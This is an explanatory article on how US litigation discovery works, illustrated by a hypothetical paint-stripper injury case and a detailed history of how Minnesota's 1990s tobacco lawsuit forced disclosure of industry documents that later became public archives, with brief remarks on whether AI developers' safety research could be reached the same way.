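# How litigation discovery exposed concealed corporate hazard research, and whether it would reach AI developers

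## How does a lawsuit force a company to hand over its own research?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, before trial, in which each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. In the United States, it has been one of the main ways for outsiders to learn what companies privately knew about their products. In *INDRA*, a paper about searching such records with AI, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) estimate that five decades of US litigation have released hundreds of millions of pages of once-secret records from makers of tobacco, drugs, chemicals, food, firearms and fossil fuels. Some of those pages contained research on hazards that conflicted with what the company had told the public or its regulators. Well-known examples concern cigarettes, the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, the painkillers Vioxx and OxyContin, the weedkiller Roundup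 and, most recently, social media. AI developers now do a great deal of internal safety testing, which raises the question of how much of it a court could make them disclose, and how much of that the public would see.

Suppose a customer named Ruth Keller uses a paint stripper at home for several years and develops liver disease. She suspects that the manufacturer's toxicologists had seen the same damage in rats. As a member of the public, she has no right to see the rat study, so she sues.

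### Getting past the motion to dismiss

Keller's lawyer files a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges and the legal claims based on them. The manufacturer will probably respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that her factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. A bare conclusion ("the company knew") doesn't count. The judge doesn't weigh evidence at this stage, which helps Keller, but she has to write the complaint without the company's files. She can use her medical records, published studies, a regulator's warning, and perhaps a former employee's account. Judges often delay discovery until they have ruled on the motion, although the federal rules don't require them to.

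Plaintiffs therefore need some information to get more. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this a "Catch-22" and finds it throughout disputes over AI and other automated systems, often long after the complaint. The paper looks at 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Those parties faced the same kind of difficulty, but the count is a poor guide to Keller's chances because the TrueAllele disputes the paper discusses at length were criminal prosecutions, where the civil discovery rules don't apply.

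She can't get around it by questioning the toxicologists before she sues. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 27 allows testimony to be taken before a lawsuit only to preserve that testimony, and the person asking must already be able to tell the court what facts it would establish.

### Asking for the documents

If the complaint survives in federal court, Rules 26 to 37 govern most of what follows, and the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces them. State courts have their own versions. The lawyers must normally meet to plan discovery before either side can begin it. Within 14 days of that meeting, each side must turn over certain information without being asked, including copies or descriptions of the documents it "may use to support its claims or defenses". The manufacturer is unlikely to use a rat study that hurts its case, so it doesn't have to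 disclose the study until Keller asks for it.

Rule 34 lets a party demand documents, data and physical objects that the other side has in its "possession, custody, or control". Keller can request a category of documents without knowing that any particular one exists, as long as she describes the category "with reasonable particularity". She could ask, for example, for all studies, drafts and correspondence since 1995 on the solvent's effects on the liver. The manufacturer then has 30 days to respond in writing. If it objects, it must give its reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection.

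How far she can reach depends on Rule 26(b)(1), which contains two tests. The material must be relevant to a party's claim or defence, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- each side's resources
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues
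- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit

Material can pass both tests even if it would be inadmissible at trial. The rat study passes easily, but a demand for every email any employee ever sent about the solvent probably doesn't. The access factor tends to help someone in Keller's position, because the company holds nearly all the evidence. But the rulemakers added proportionality to the definition of scope only in 2015, and some judges took the change as an instruction to cut back discovery. IAALS (2016), a legal research institute at the University of Denver, cited a federal court in New Mexico that thought the amendments encouraged judges to "put their thumbs on the scale" in favour of narrower discovery.

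The manufacturer then searches its own files. Lawyers for the two sides bargain over whose mailboxes to search, for which years and with which search terms. The company's reviewers, usually with the help of software, pick out the documents that answer the request. The company can also declare that some sources, such as old backup tapes, would cost too much to reach, though a judge can overrule it. Keller's side sees only what the company hands over. Her main protection is that a lawyer must sign the company's response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules. If the certification is false and the lawyer had no substantial justification for it, a judge must impose a sanction.

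### What the company can hold back

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications made with a lawyer to get legal advice. It protects the communication but not the underlying facts. If a toxicologist writes to the company's lawyer to ask whether the law requires a warning label, and attaches a rat study, the company can withhold the letter but can't withhold the study merely because it was attached. Under the crime-fraud exception, the privilege doesn't cover communications that further a crime or fraud.

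Work product is material that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. If the company's lawyers commission a new analysis of the rat data after Keller sues, that analysis is work product. This protection is partly weaker than the privilege, because Keller can obtain the analysis if she shows that she substantially needs it and couldn't get an equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories from disclosure.

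A company that withholds a document on either ground has to make the claim openly and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess it. Companies usually do this in a privilege log, a list with an entry for each document or group of documents, although the federal rules don't require one, as Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) notes. Amendments that the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) adopted, in force since December 2025, require the parties to discuss at the outset when and how they will describe the documents they withhold. The log is often Keller's only sign that a document exists, and an entry such as "toxicologist to counsel, liver data, 2009" gives her something to challenge.

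### Questioning people and enforcing the rules

Akselrad and Proctor warn that business records released through litigation can't always be taken at face value, because some authors wrote "with one eye on future discovery". Keller's lawyer can use a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, to ask the author of a memo what it meant and who read it. Each side can take ten depositions of up to seven hours each, unless the judge or the parties agree to more.

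Individual employees can truthfully answer that a subject belonged to another department. Under Rule 30(b)(6), Keller's lawyer can instead name the company itself as the witness and list the topics. The company must then send one or more people to testify to what it knows or could reasonably find out.

A contract laboratory that is not a party to the case may also have the rat study. Under Rule 45, Keller's lawyer can subpoena it from the laboratory. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Rule 45. Subpoena* sets out the added protections for people outside the lawsuit. A judge must cancel or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, may do so to protect confidential research, and must spare the outsider significant expense when ordering it to comply over its objection. Cen and colleagues note that an AI developer gets this added protection whenever the lawsuit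 targets a business that bought the developer's system.

If the manufacturer stalls, Keller can file a motion to compel under Rule 37, which treats an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. The losing side usually pays the other's costs for the motion. The penalties for defying the resulting order are much harsher. The judge can treat disputed facts as established (for example, that the company knew of the liver damage in 2009), strike out the company's defences, hold it in contempt or enter judgment against it. Most of these penalties require a court order first, so a plaintiff who never seeks one gets little out of Rule 37.

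All of this costs far more than one person's liver claim is likely to justify. But a product that injured Keller has probably injured others, and their cases can join hers in a coordinated proceeding, where one judge manages many lawsuits with shared discovery. The federal form is multidistrict litigation, which Congress created in 1968. HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025) reports that it accounts for more than half of all pending civil cases in federal court. Under Rule 26(b)(1), a search that would be out of proportion for one plaintiff may be reasonable for five thousand, who can split the cost of reading the results.

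### Production and publication

Suppose the manufacturer finally hands over two million pages, including the rat study, a step lawyers call production. This gives the study to Keller's lawyers but not to the public.

A court order called a protective order usually limits who may see documents from discovery and how they may use them. Rule 26(c) allows one for "good cause" to protect interests that include trade secrets and "other confidential research", a phrase that fits internal safety studies fairly well. In large cases, the two sides commonly agree on the order early because it speeds up production, and the company then marks its own documents confidential.

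The two million pages don't go to the courthouse either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Filing of Discovery Documents* explains that under Rule 5(d) the parties must not file most discovery material until they use it in the case, and that court's local rule then allows only the excerpts that bear directly on the matter at hand. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Filing Discovery* (2020) says discovery material can enter the file as an exhibit supporting a motion or a reply to one, or through use at a trial or hearing. So the rat study reaches the court's file only when a lawyer has a reason to put it there. For example, the manufacturer might ask the judge to rule for it without a trial, and Keller might attach the study to her opposition.

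Even then the manufacturer can ask the judge to seal a filed document, which keeps it out of the public record unless it is later unsealed. For many filings the judge applies a stricter test than "good cause", and newspapers or other outsiders can sometimes intervene to argue for release. If the case goes to trial, the lawyers will normally show the study to the jury in open court.

Few cases get that far. Most lawsuits that survive the early motions settle, many of them after production but before anyone has put the important documents on the public record. Cen and colleagues found that when court-ordered disclosure in AI-related cases revealed clear flaws in the system, it often led to a settlement. A damning rat study makes the manufacturer willing to pay more to avoid a trial, and Keller, who has medical bills, has strong reason to accept. The protective order generally stays in force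 after the case ends and may require her lawyers to return or destroy their copies of the documents.

### Why discovery reaches further in the United States

Keller would have had a harder time in most other countries. Hazard's *Discovery and the Role of the Judge in Civil Law Jurisdictions* says that pretrial discovery in the strict sense is "entirely unavailable" in civil-law systems, such as those of France and Germany. Judges there take charge of gathering evidence, and a party who wants a document from an opponent generally has to identify it fairly closely. In the United States, the parties' lawyers run the investigation and can demand whole categories of documents without asking a judge first. England, also a common-law country, has document disclosure but no routine equivalent of the American deposition.

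The gap is narrowing for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough "facts and evidence" to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective, but the defendant can rebut that presumption.

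That is a serious penalty, in some ways harsher than Rule 37. But the threshold for obtaining disclosure looks higher than the American one, since Keller needed only allegations to get past the motion to dismiss. The law firm Freshfields considers Article 9 rather unclear about what a claimant must show for plausibility. The directive also limits disclosure to what is "necessary and proportionate" and provides for keeping trade secrets confidential even after the case ends.

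### Regulators, leaks and public records

A private plaintiff can learn more than a government agency. An agency that approves or monitors a product often works from what the company sends it, mainly the studies and reports that the law requires. Those may not include an abandoned pilot study, a draft with a blunter conclusion, or the marketing department's emails about either. Keller's request is defined by subject, so it covers all of these, and her lawyer can then question the people who wrote them.

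An agency is at a disadvantage when it relies on what companies submit, but it doesn't always have to. Many agencies and state attorneys general can issue an investigative subpoena, often called a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce records before any lawsuit exists. They therefore don't have to survive a motion to dismiss first. The drafters of Rule 45 noted in 1937 that separate statutes authorize such subpoenas, and the agencies they listed included the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An agency still has to suspect something before it will use this power.

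Internal documents also get out without any compulsion. In a leak, someone chooses which documents to pass to the press or the public. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing, often to an agency and often under a statute that forbids retaliation, but the public may never see the evidence. A freedom-of-information request reaches only records that a government body holds, so it won't produce the rat study if the company never sent that study to its regulator. None of these routes makes a company search its own files or puts its scientists under oath.

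Leaked documents start many lawsuits because they give a plaintiff internal evidence before discovery begins. If a former laboratory technician had posted a single page of the rat study online, Keller's lawyer could have quoted it in the complaint, and the manufacturer's motion to dismiss would have been much weaker.

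## How did Minnesota open the tobacco companies' files?

American smokers who sued cigarette makers were in Ruth Keller's position. The first sued in 1954, and for forty years they saw very little of what the companies knew. In August 1994 the State of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the industry together, and by May 1998 they had forced it to produce about 35 million pages of documents. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) gives the fullest account. All three writers represented the plaintiffs, so their quotations from the documents are safer to rely on than their conclusions about the industry. *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (McDermott, 2002), written by a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, tells much of the same story from the industry's side.

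### Why smokers kept losing

Lawyers usually divide tobacco litigation into three waves. The first began in the 1950s, after published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies won by contesting causation. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, tried in 1960, the jury found for the companies, and the judge was sure the jurors had not accepted that cigarettes caused the smoker's cancer. The appeals court added that a manufacturer is liable only for risks it could reasonably foresee and doesn't insure customers "against the unknowable".

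That made a company's private knowledge central to the case, and smokers had no way to show it. Ciresi and colleagues think documents already in the industry's files would "surely" have changed the *Lartigue* verdict. Nobody can test that, but in 1970 David Hardy, one of the industry's longtime outside lawyers, warned Brown & Williamson that proof of a company's actual knowledge would have a "devastating" effect on judge and jury.

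The second wave came in the 1980s. Cigarette packs had carried health warnings since 1966, and the companies now argued that everybody knew the risks and smokers had chosen to take them, while still denying that anyone had proved those risks. Addiction was the weak point in this defence. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, passed on a warning from Hardy's law firm: "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'."

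The expense of litigation defeated these plaintiffs as much as the companies' arguments did. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo, paraphrasing General Patton, that the company had won by making the plaintiffs spend all their money. The companies resisted even basic requests until a judge ordered them to comply. They questioned dozens of minor witnesses around the country, often just before trial. They also got confidentiality orders on whatever they handed over, so one smoker's lawyer couldn't share documents with the next.

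Two New Jersey cases made some progress anyway. In *Cipollone v. Liggett*, a judge for the first time compelled the industry to release thousands of pages of confidential documents. Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, says that case and others in the 1980s produced about 1.7 million pages. In the companion case, *Haines v. Liggett*, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' privilege claims, and wrote that the industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation". An appeals court threw out the ruling on procedural grounds and took Sarokin off the case, partly because of that remark. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco cases, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because of the expense, before any court had made a final decision on the privilege claims.

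### The Williams leak and the states' lawsuits

In 1994, about 4,000 pages of documents from Brown & Williamson and its British affiliates, the BAT Group, became public. They came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to analysing them. Among other things, the documents showed that industry lawyers encouraged research that kept up a "controversy" over smoking and disease, and suppressed research that would have settled it.

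McDermott calls this theft. In his account, Williams tried to extort money from Brown & Williamson and then defied a Kentucky injunction by giving the documents to lawyers who were suing the company. He says many of the documents were privileged on their face, but copies soon reached a university library, the internet and members of Congress, and by then no court could make them confidential again.

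The leak, congressional hearings and disclosures by the head of the Food and Drug Administration set off the third wave of lawsuits, in which states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Mississippi and Minnesota were the first to file. The industry's favourite defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was weaker against a state. States were also much harder to wear down than individual plaintiffs represented by small law firms.

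### Asking for what nobody had seen

In 1994, many plaintiffs' lawyers believed they already had the documents they needed. The companies offered Minnesota those same documents, which were everything they had produced in earlier cases. Minnesota refused the offer and obtained far more as a result, according to figures from Ciresi and colleagues. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and went on to produce more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and the BAT Group from none to several million.

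Their total for all the defendants is about 35 million. Some sources give 33 million, probably because people counted at different dates and rounded differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* put the figure above 30 million in May 1997, a year before the case ended, and McDermott also writes "more than 30 million".

The companies objected to almost every request. Their lawyers claimed not to know what Minnesota meant by "smoking and health" or "addictive", and the plaintiffs had to file one motion to compel after another.

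The most useful early dispute was over indexes. After *Cipollone*, the industry's lawyers had catalogued its documents on smoking and health, and R.J. Reynolds alone had spent $90 million on the work. When Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered both sides to produce any index they had, the companies first said they had none that fit the order, then argued that the indexes were protected as work product because lawyers had made them for litigation.

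Fitzpatrick agreed that they were work product but ordered partial disclosure. The companies could black out anything that revealed a lawyer's thinking. However, the companies had to hand over basic facts about each document, such as its date, author, recipients and title, because Minnesota had shown enough need and hardship to override the protection for ordinary work product.

To show the hardship, the judge used an estimate that the industry might produce nine million pages. Five lawyers each reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day and five days a week, would get through 18,000 pages a week. They would need 500 weeks to finish, or about nine and a half years, which the judge gave as nine. The industry eventually produced 35 million pages, which would take the same five lawyers about 37 years. Reading them all in one year would take 187 lawyers.

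The companies appealed all the way to the US Supreme Court and lost. The dispute had lasted sixteen months and taken eight orders from the trial court. McDermott complains that the plaintiffs got, free of charge, the product of hundreds of thousands of hours of their opponents' legal work. The plaintiffs learned from the indexes which documents existed, so they could request particular ones and see what the companies were withholding.

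Walburn says the team read the companies' documents one page at a time, including thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. They copied one or two per cent of what reached the Minneapolis depository, and lawyers for other states later used those copies in their own cases.

### Research kept abroad

Philip Morris did some of its most important health research through foreign companies it owned, chiefly INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne. A senior Philip Morris officer described Cologne as a place to do "some of the things which we are reluctant to do in this country". The company's vice president for research wrote that it had "gone to great pains to eliminate any written contact with INBIFO".

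Well into discovery, the plaintiffs learned that Philip Morris wasn't producing everything these affiliates held. The company argued that the affiliates were separate businesses and not parties to the lawsuit. But courts generally treat a subsidiary's files as within the parent's control. In March 1997 Fitzpatrick ordered production and called the company's conduct "an egregious attempt to hide information".

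American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had absorbed, never fully complied with a court order to produce documents held by its former affiliates and its law firm. The judge struck out its privilege claims over some of the documents and imposed penalties that came to $500,000 by the end of the case. He also told the jury it could assume that the missing research was unfavourable. The fines were small for a company with billions at stake, and it may have expected to lose less money by defying the order than by releasing the documents.

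### What the companies knew and what they told smokers

On 4 January 1954 every leading American cigarette maker except Liggett signed a newspaper advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". The companies promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and announced a joint committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund it. Ciresi and colleagues compared statements like this one with the companies' internal papers.

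| Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|
| 1953: Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, surveys cancer research and writes that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer | 1954: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health" (the Frank Statement) |
| 1958: three British scientists visit the American industry and report that everyone they met, with one exception, believed smoking causes lung cancer | 1969: "there is no demonstrated causal relationship between smoking and any disease" (Council for Tobacco Research) |
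| 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel writes that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company is in the business of selling it | 1988: "Claims that cigarettes are addictive contradict common sense" (Tobacco Institute) |
| 1970: a senior Philip Morris scientist tells the company's president that "we are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegations" | 1970: the industry supports "totally independent" research and "the findings are not secret" (Tobacco Institute) |

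These documents prove different things. Teague was summarising published studies, so his survey shows that R.J. Reynolds understood the evidence, not that it had secret evidence of its own. The 1958 report records what British visitors heard from individual scientists and officials, so it doesn't quite support the claim by Ciresi and colleagues that most American tobacco companies "secretly believed" smoking caused lung cancer. The 1963 memo is harder to dismiss because the company's top lawyer wrote it.

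The closest match to Keller's rat study is the "mouse house", a laboratory where R.J. Reynolds exposed animals to cigarette smoke from 1967. Early results showed marked emphysema. In 1970 the company abruptly closed the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists, citing business reasons. But in the 1997 *Report of Special Master*, Gehan, who reviewed the privilege claims for the court, cites a memo in which a BAT scientist gave a different explanation. According to the memo, the American companies had tacitly agreed not to do biological research in-house, and R.J. Reynolds closed the laboratory after the president of Philip Morris complained to his counterpart there. In 1968 Philip Morris's research director had also written of a "gentlemans agreement".

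The companies accused Minnesota of picking out the worst documents, which is a fair worry about any selection from 35 million pages. But they had every page, and Gehan later found that they offered nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

As late as March 1998, the chief executive of Philip Morris testified, "I don't know if anybody has died," when asked at the Minnesota trial how many people had died from smoking.

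### Sending science through lawyers

By then the main fight was over more than 230,000 documents that the companies had withheld, claiming privilege. A surprising number were about science. R.J. Reynolds alone listed over 19,000 documents on smoking and health research, roughly 40 per cent of its claims.

In its privilege log, one company described a report by one of its scientists as prepared at the legal department's request to help lawyers advise on "a smoking and health issue". The report, when finally released, was a 1955 paper by the chemist Alan Rodgman, "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", and its title page didn't mention a lawyer. Ciresi and colleagues admit that the Rodgman reports look "fairly innocuous" now, since they describe evidence that later became common knowledge. But he was writing nine years before the US surgeon general declared that smoking caused lung cancer in men,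 when the industry was telling the public that the question was open.

Lawyers also chose some of the research. The Council for Tobacco Research had an independent board of scientists to award its grants, but industry lawyers picked a separate group of "special projects". According to a Liggett document, a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it and a "lawyers' special project" if he didn't. In 1978 the chairman of the scientific board suggested renaming the council the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". The companies claimed privilege for the results of the lawyers' projects.

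Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. In 1984 Philip Morris dismissed Victor DeNoble, who had been studying nicotine, and shut down his programme. A document the company had withheld concludes that it did so because of an unfavourable analysis by its outside lawyers. Yet the document also dates the dismissal to the spring, before the July letter enclosing the analysis, and its author had found no internal record of the reason. The lawyers may have objected earlier, but the document doesn't show it.

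### The crime-fraud exception

Minnesota had two arguments for obtaining the withheld documents. The simpler one was that most had never been privileged. A manufacturer has to stay informed about the hazards of its products whether or not anyone sues, so research done for that purpose is ordinary business, even if a lawyer gets a copy.

The other argument was the crime-fraud exception, which can remove the privilege even from genuine legal advice if the advice helps with current or planned wrongdoing. A client who asks a lawyer how to deal with a past fraud normally keeps the privilege.

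Under Minnesota law, the party seeking the documents had to make a preliminary showing that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and was closely related to it. Courts ask for less than full proof because the best evidence is often in the disputed documents. A judge can therefore read them privately first if there are reasonable grounds to think they will reveal wrongdoing.

Minnesota argued that the companies had promised in the Frank Statement to investigate smoking and publish what they found, then used lawyers to keep the bad results secret while still telling smokers that nothing was proved. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that the evidence was enough for a preliminary finding of crime or fraud. He cautioned, according to the Los Angeles Times, that he had not decided whether either had occurred.

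The companies argued for a stricter test, under which Minnesota would have to prove every element of fraud, including that people had relied on the false statements. Fitzpatrick had appointed a lawyer, Mark Gehan, as the court's special master to examine the privilege claims. Gehan rejected the companies' test, partly because the consumer protection laws in the case didn't require reliance. But he required more than a preliminary showing. He asked whether fraudulent conduct was more likely than not, and found that it was.

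### Judging documents by category

No one could read every document. Fitzpatrick calculated that reviewing 150,000 documents at five minutes each would take the special master 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, and the number of claims later passed 230,000. The companies proposed that the special master start with about twenty documents, and their lawyer told the court "we'll see" about the rest.

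Fitzpatrick instead had the documents sorted by subject. The companies wouldn't suggest categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list of fourteen, which included scientific research, public statements and advertising. Gehan would read a random sample from each category and use it to rule on the whole category.

Gehan began with about 2,000 documents from Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers, which had settled and given up its privilege. The other companies objected that they had shared the documents as part of a joint defence, and Gehan agreed that Liggett couldn't waive that protection for them. He still recommended releasing 834 of them, either because they weren't privileged or because the crime-fraud exception applied.

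Gehan next reviewed the other companies' documents. The companies learned in advance which ones he had drawn for his sample and promptly dropped their claims over many of them, which would have made the remaining claims look stronger. He kept the dropped documents in the sample. In February 1998, with the trial under way, he recommended releasing four of the fourteen categories, about 39,000 documents. McCallum (1998), in *Court official recommends chunk of tobacco documents stay sealed*, reported that more than 200,000 would remain secret, so the companies lost roughly one claim in six.

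Fitzpatrick adopted the recommendation in March. Gehan, the special master, had read samples of the 39,000 documents, but nobody in the court system had read most of them. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds overstated this in the Los Angeles Times' *Court Orders Release of Industry Documents*, protesting that neither a judge nor the special master had looked at the documents. McDermott says Philip Morris had about three hours to defend 175 sample documents, or about a minute each. He also says Fitzpatrick accepted that some properly privileged papers would be released with the rest.

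Ciresi and colleagues answer that the companies could have called any witness at the October hearings but called none. The companies instead filed more than a thousand pages of argument and fifty boxes of supporting material. That addresses the complaint that they had no chance to respond, but it does little to protect a privileged letter that was in the wrong category. And because Gehan didn't rule on each document, nobody can say how many of the 39,000 lost protection because of fraud and how many had never been privileged.

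The law professors Imwinkelried and McCall (1999) raised a different objection in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*. They thought Gehan was right to order disclosure, but feared that his reasoning would discourage other companies from studying the safety of their products. They proposed a separate privilege for safety research done as honest self-criticism, which a company would lose if it misled people by publishing only part of its results. The tobacco companies would still have had to hand over their research under that rule.

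### The last appeals and the settlement

The two sides disagreed about what the 39,000 documents contained. Philip Morris's lawyer said they contained lawyers' views on the strengths and weaknesses of the case (Stawicki, 1998, *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents*). Walburn said they were "overwhelmingly" about scientific research (Associated Press, *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents*).

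The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against the companies. It held that they had waited too long to challenge the category method and found no clear error that would justify intervening. The state's Supreme Court granted a brief stay, then refused to hear the case. It called a line-by-line review "an impossibility", but said it was not deciding whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused a further stay, which was also not a ruling on the merits. The method had worked in Minnesota, but plaintiffs elsewhere could not cite a firm endorsement of it from a higher court.

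The companies handed over the documents at once, and within days lawyers were showing them to the jury. One was a 1969 letter about removing research reports from R.J. Reynolds's files. On 8 May, just before the jury was due to start deliberating, the companies settled, agreeing to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. The jury never decided whether the companies had committed fraud, but the settlement required them to keep the document depositories open to the public.

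## How did documents produced in court become public archives?

Minnesota's lawyers had obtained about 35 million pages, but at first nobody outside the case could read them. The companies had delivered them to two guarded warehouses, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, for the BAT Group's files. Under Judge Fitzpatrick's original rule, a document stayed secret until a lawyer introduced it as evidence. Lawyers introduced fewer than a thousand documents at the trial, according to *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (Weigum and Ravnitzky, 1999), so almost all of the collection would have stayed secret.

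The four largest cigarette makers themselves asked to open the files, and Fitzpatrick granted the request in March 1998, during the trial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Minnesota Ordered to Make Public 33 Million Pages of Tobacco Data*, they asked because their top executives had promised Congress that they would release whatever they had handed over in Minnesota, apart from privileged and commercially sensitive documents. Congress was then considering a national tobacco settlement. The state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, had called the request a public relations ploy, though he welcomed the order. The order probably did the companies little harm, because it left out trade secrets and everything still in dispute over privilege, and the jury was already seeing the most damaging of the other documents.

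### The Minnesota terms

The settlement in May turned that permission into a duty. The companies had to keep the Minneapolis depository open to the public for ten years and pay for it, and BAT had to do the same in Guildford. After that, the Minnesota Historical Society would take the records that weren't privileged. Whenever documents were produced in another American lawsuit over smoking and health, a copy had to reach Minneapolis within 30 days.

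That last term greatly enlarged the Minneapolis depository, which held about 26 million pages in 11,400 boxes in late 1998. By the time of the visit that the journalist Jim Carrier describes in *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (2021), it held 93 million pages in 28,455 boxes.

About 211,000 documents, including some on marketing to young people, stayed secret because the companies' privilege claims had survived. The public could see only the log entries for them.

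Documents in the warehouse could be hard to find. Weigum and Ravnitzky, who belonged to a Minnesota anti-smoking group, complained that a visitor interested in lung cancer needed at least fifteen separate searches, because each company had its own index and its own privilege log. Many entries had no title, and others were too vague to help. A paper on how certain ingredients cause cancer might be listed only as "research". Visitors could ask for three boxes at a time. The staff recorded who had looked at which boxes, and the tobacco companies could see those records.

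The companies' lawyers had made much better indexes for their own use. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion* reported that the settlement required the companies to release these indexes. The court ordered their release in November 1998, but an appeal was still pending when Weigum and Ravnitzky wrote in 1999.

### From the warehouse to the web

In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 other states. The Master Settlement Agreement (Idaho Attorney General, 2018) required them to put their documents on public websites. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the major companies had violated federal racketeering law, and her *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* went further than the agreement. The companies had to pay under all three sets of terms.

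| | Minnesota settlement (1998) | Master Settlement Agreement (1998) | Federal order (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford | Company websites | Company websites, with paper copies to Minneapolis |
| New documents from | US lawsuits over smoking and health | US lawsuits over smoking and health | US lawsuits and agency proceedings over smoking and health, marketing, addiction or low-tar cigarettes |
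| Deadline for new documents | 30 days | 45 days | 45 days online, 30 days on paper |
| Original end date | Ten years | 30 June 2010 | 1 September 2016 |

Kessler also narrowed the exemptions. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, a company could withhold any document that it "continues to claim" was privileged, a trade secret or "confidential or proprietary business information". Kessler dropped the last category, which a company could have applied to most of its internal research. If only part of a document was privileged or a trade secret, the company had to black out that part and publish the rest. She made the companies review their trade-secret claims every three years, since many trade secrets lose much of their value with age.

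Her order gave the public much more information about the withheld documents. The websites had to include a searchable entry for each one, with its date, author and recipients. If a document was withheld as privileged, its entry had to explain the privilege claim in enough detail for an opponent or a court to assess it, and had to record any ruling that had rejected the claim.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) copied the documents from the companies' websites into its own archive, so public access no longer depended on the companies. In the same court's *Consent Order* (2011), Philip Morris, its parent Altria and R.J. Reynolds agreed to pay $6.25 million to improve the UCSF archive. In return, they no longer had to index the people, organisations and brands mentioned in each document.

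The archive lists withheld documents and marks them with a lock. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* advises readers to look for an unrestricted copy, because one sometimes exists elsewhere in the collection. A separate collection holds documents that the companies first withheld from the federal government as privileged. The companies surrendered some voluntarily after the government challenged their privilege claims, and the court forced them to release others (UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection*).

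The Minneapolis depository closed to the public on 31 August 2021. Carrier reported that most of its contents were online and that the paper copies would be shredded. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order #114* (2021), issued that October, stated, however, that the historical society would take many of the materials.

It didn't want the privileged documents, which filled about 851 boxes in a locked room that even the depository's staff could enter only with a company representative. Judge Paul Friedman, who now had the case, considered sending them back to the companies, storing them at UCSF under lock, or destroying them. He pointed out that an outside custodian would have no authority to search the boxes if a future court demanded something in them. In February 2022 he told the companies to keep any privileged documents they took back for at least five years, so that duty could end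 in 2027.

Friedman took more care over the papers from Fitzpatrick's own chambers. According to *Memorandum Opinion and Order #120* (2022), he wanted to personally review every document the companies withheld from that collection. He also told the staff to leave a placeholder in the box for each one so the public would know something was missing.

### Juul and the opioid companies

Later settlements copied the idea, with mixed results. North Carolina's 2021 settlement with Juul, the e-cigarette maker, included publishing the company's documents. Glantz complained in *Federal judge orders Philip Morris to release documents from Juul litigation* (2023) that after more than two years none of them had reached a public depository. He thought the state and Juul might be arguing over what to redact in particular documents, but found it hard to believe that none was ready.

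As Glantz's title indicates, a judge had just ordered Philip Morris to release its own documents from lawsuits over Juul, in which Altria had bought a large stake. The order came in the old racketeering case, where Kessler's terms covered documents from future lawsuits and so could apply to litigation over a product that didn't exist in 2006.

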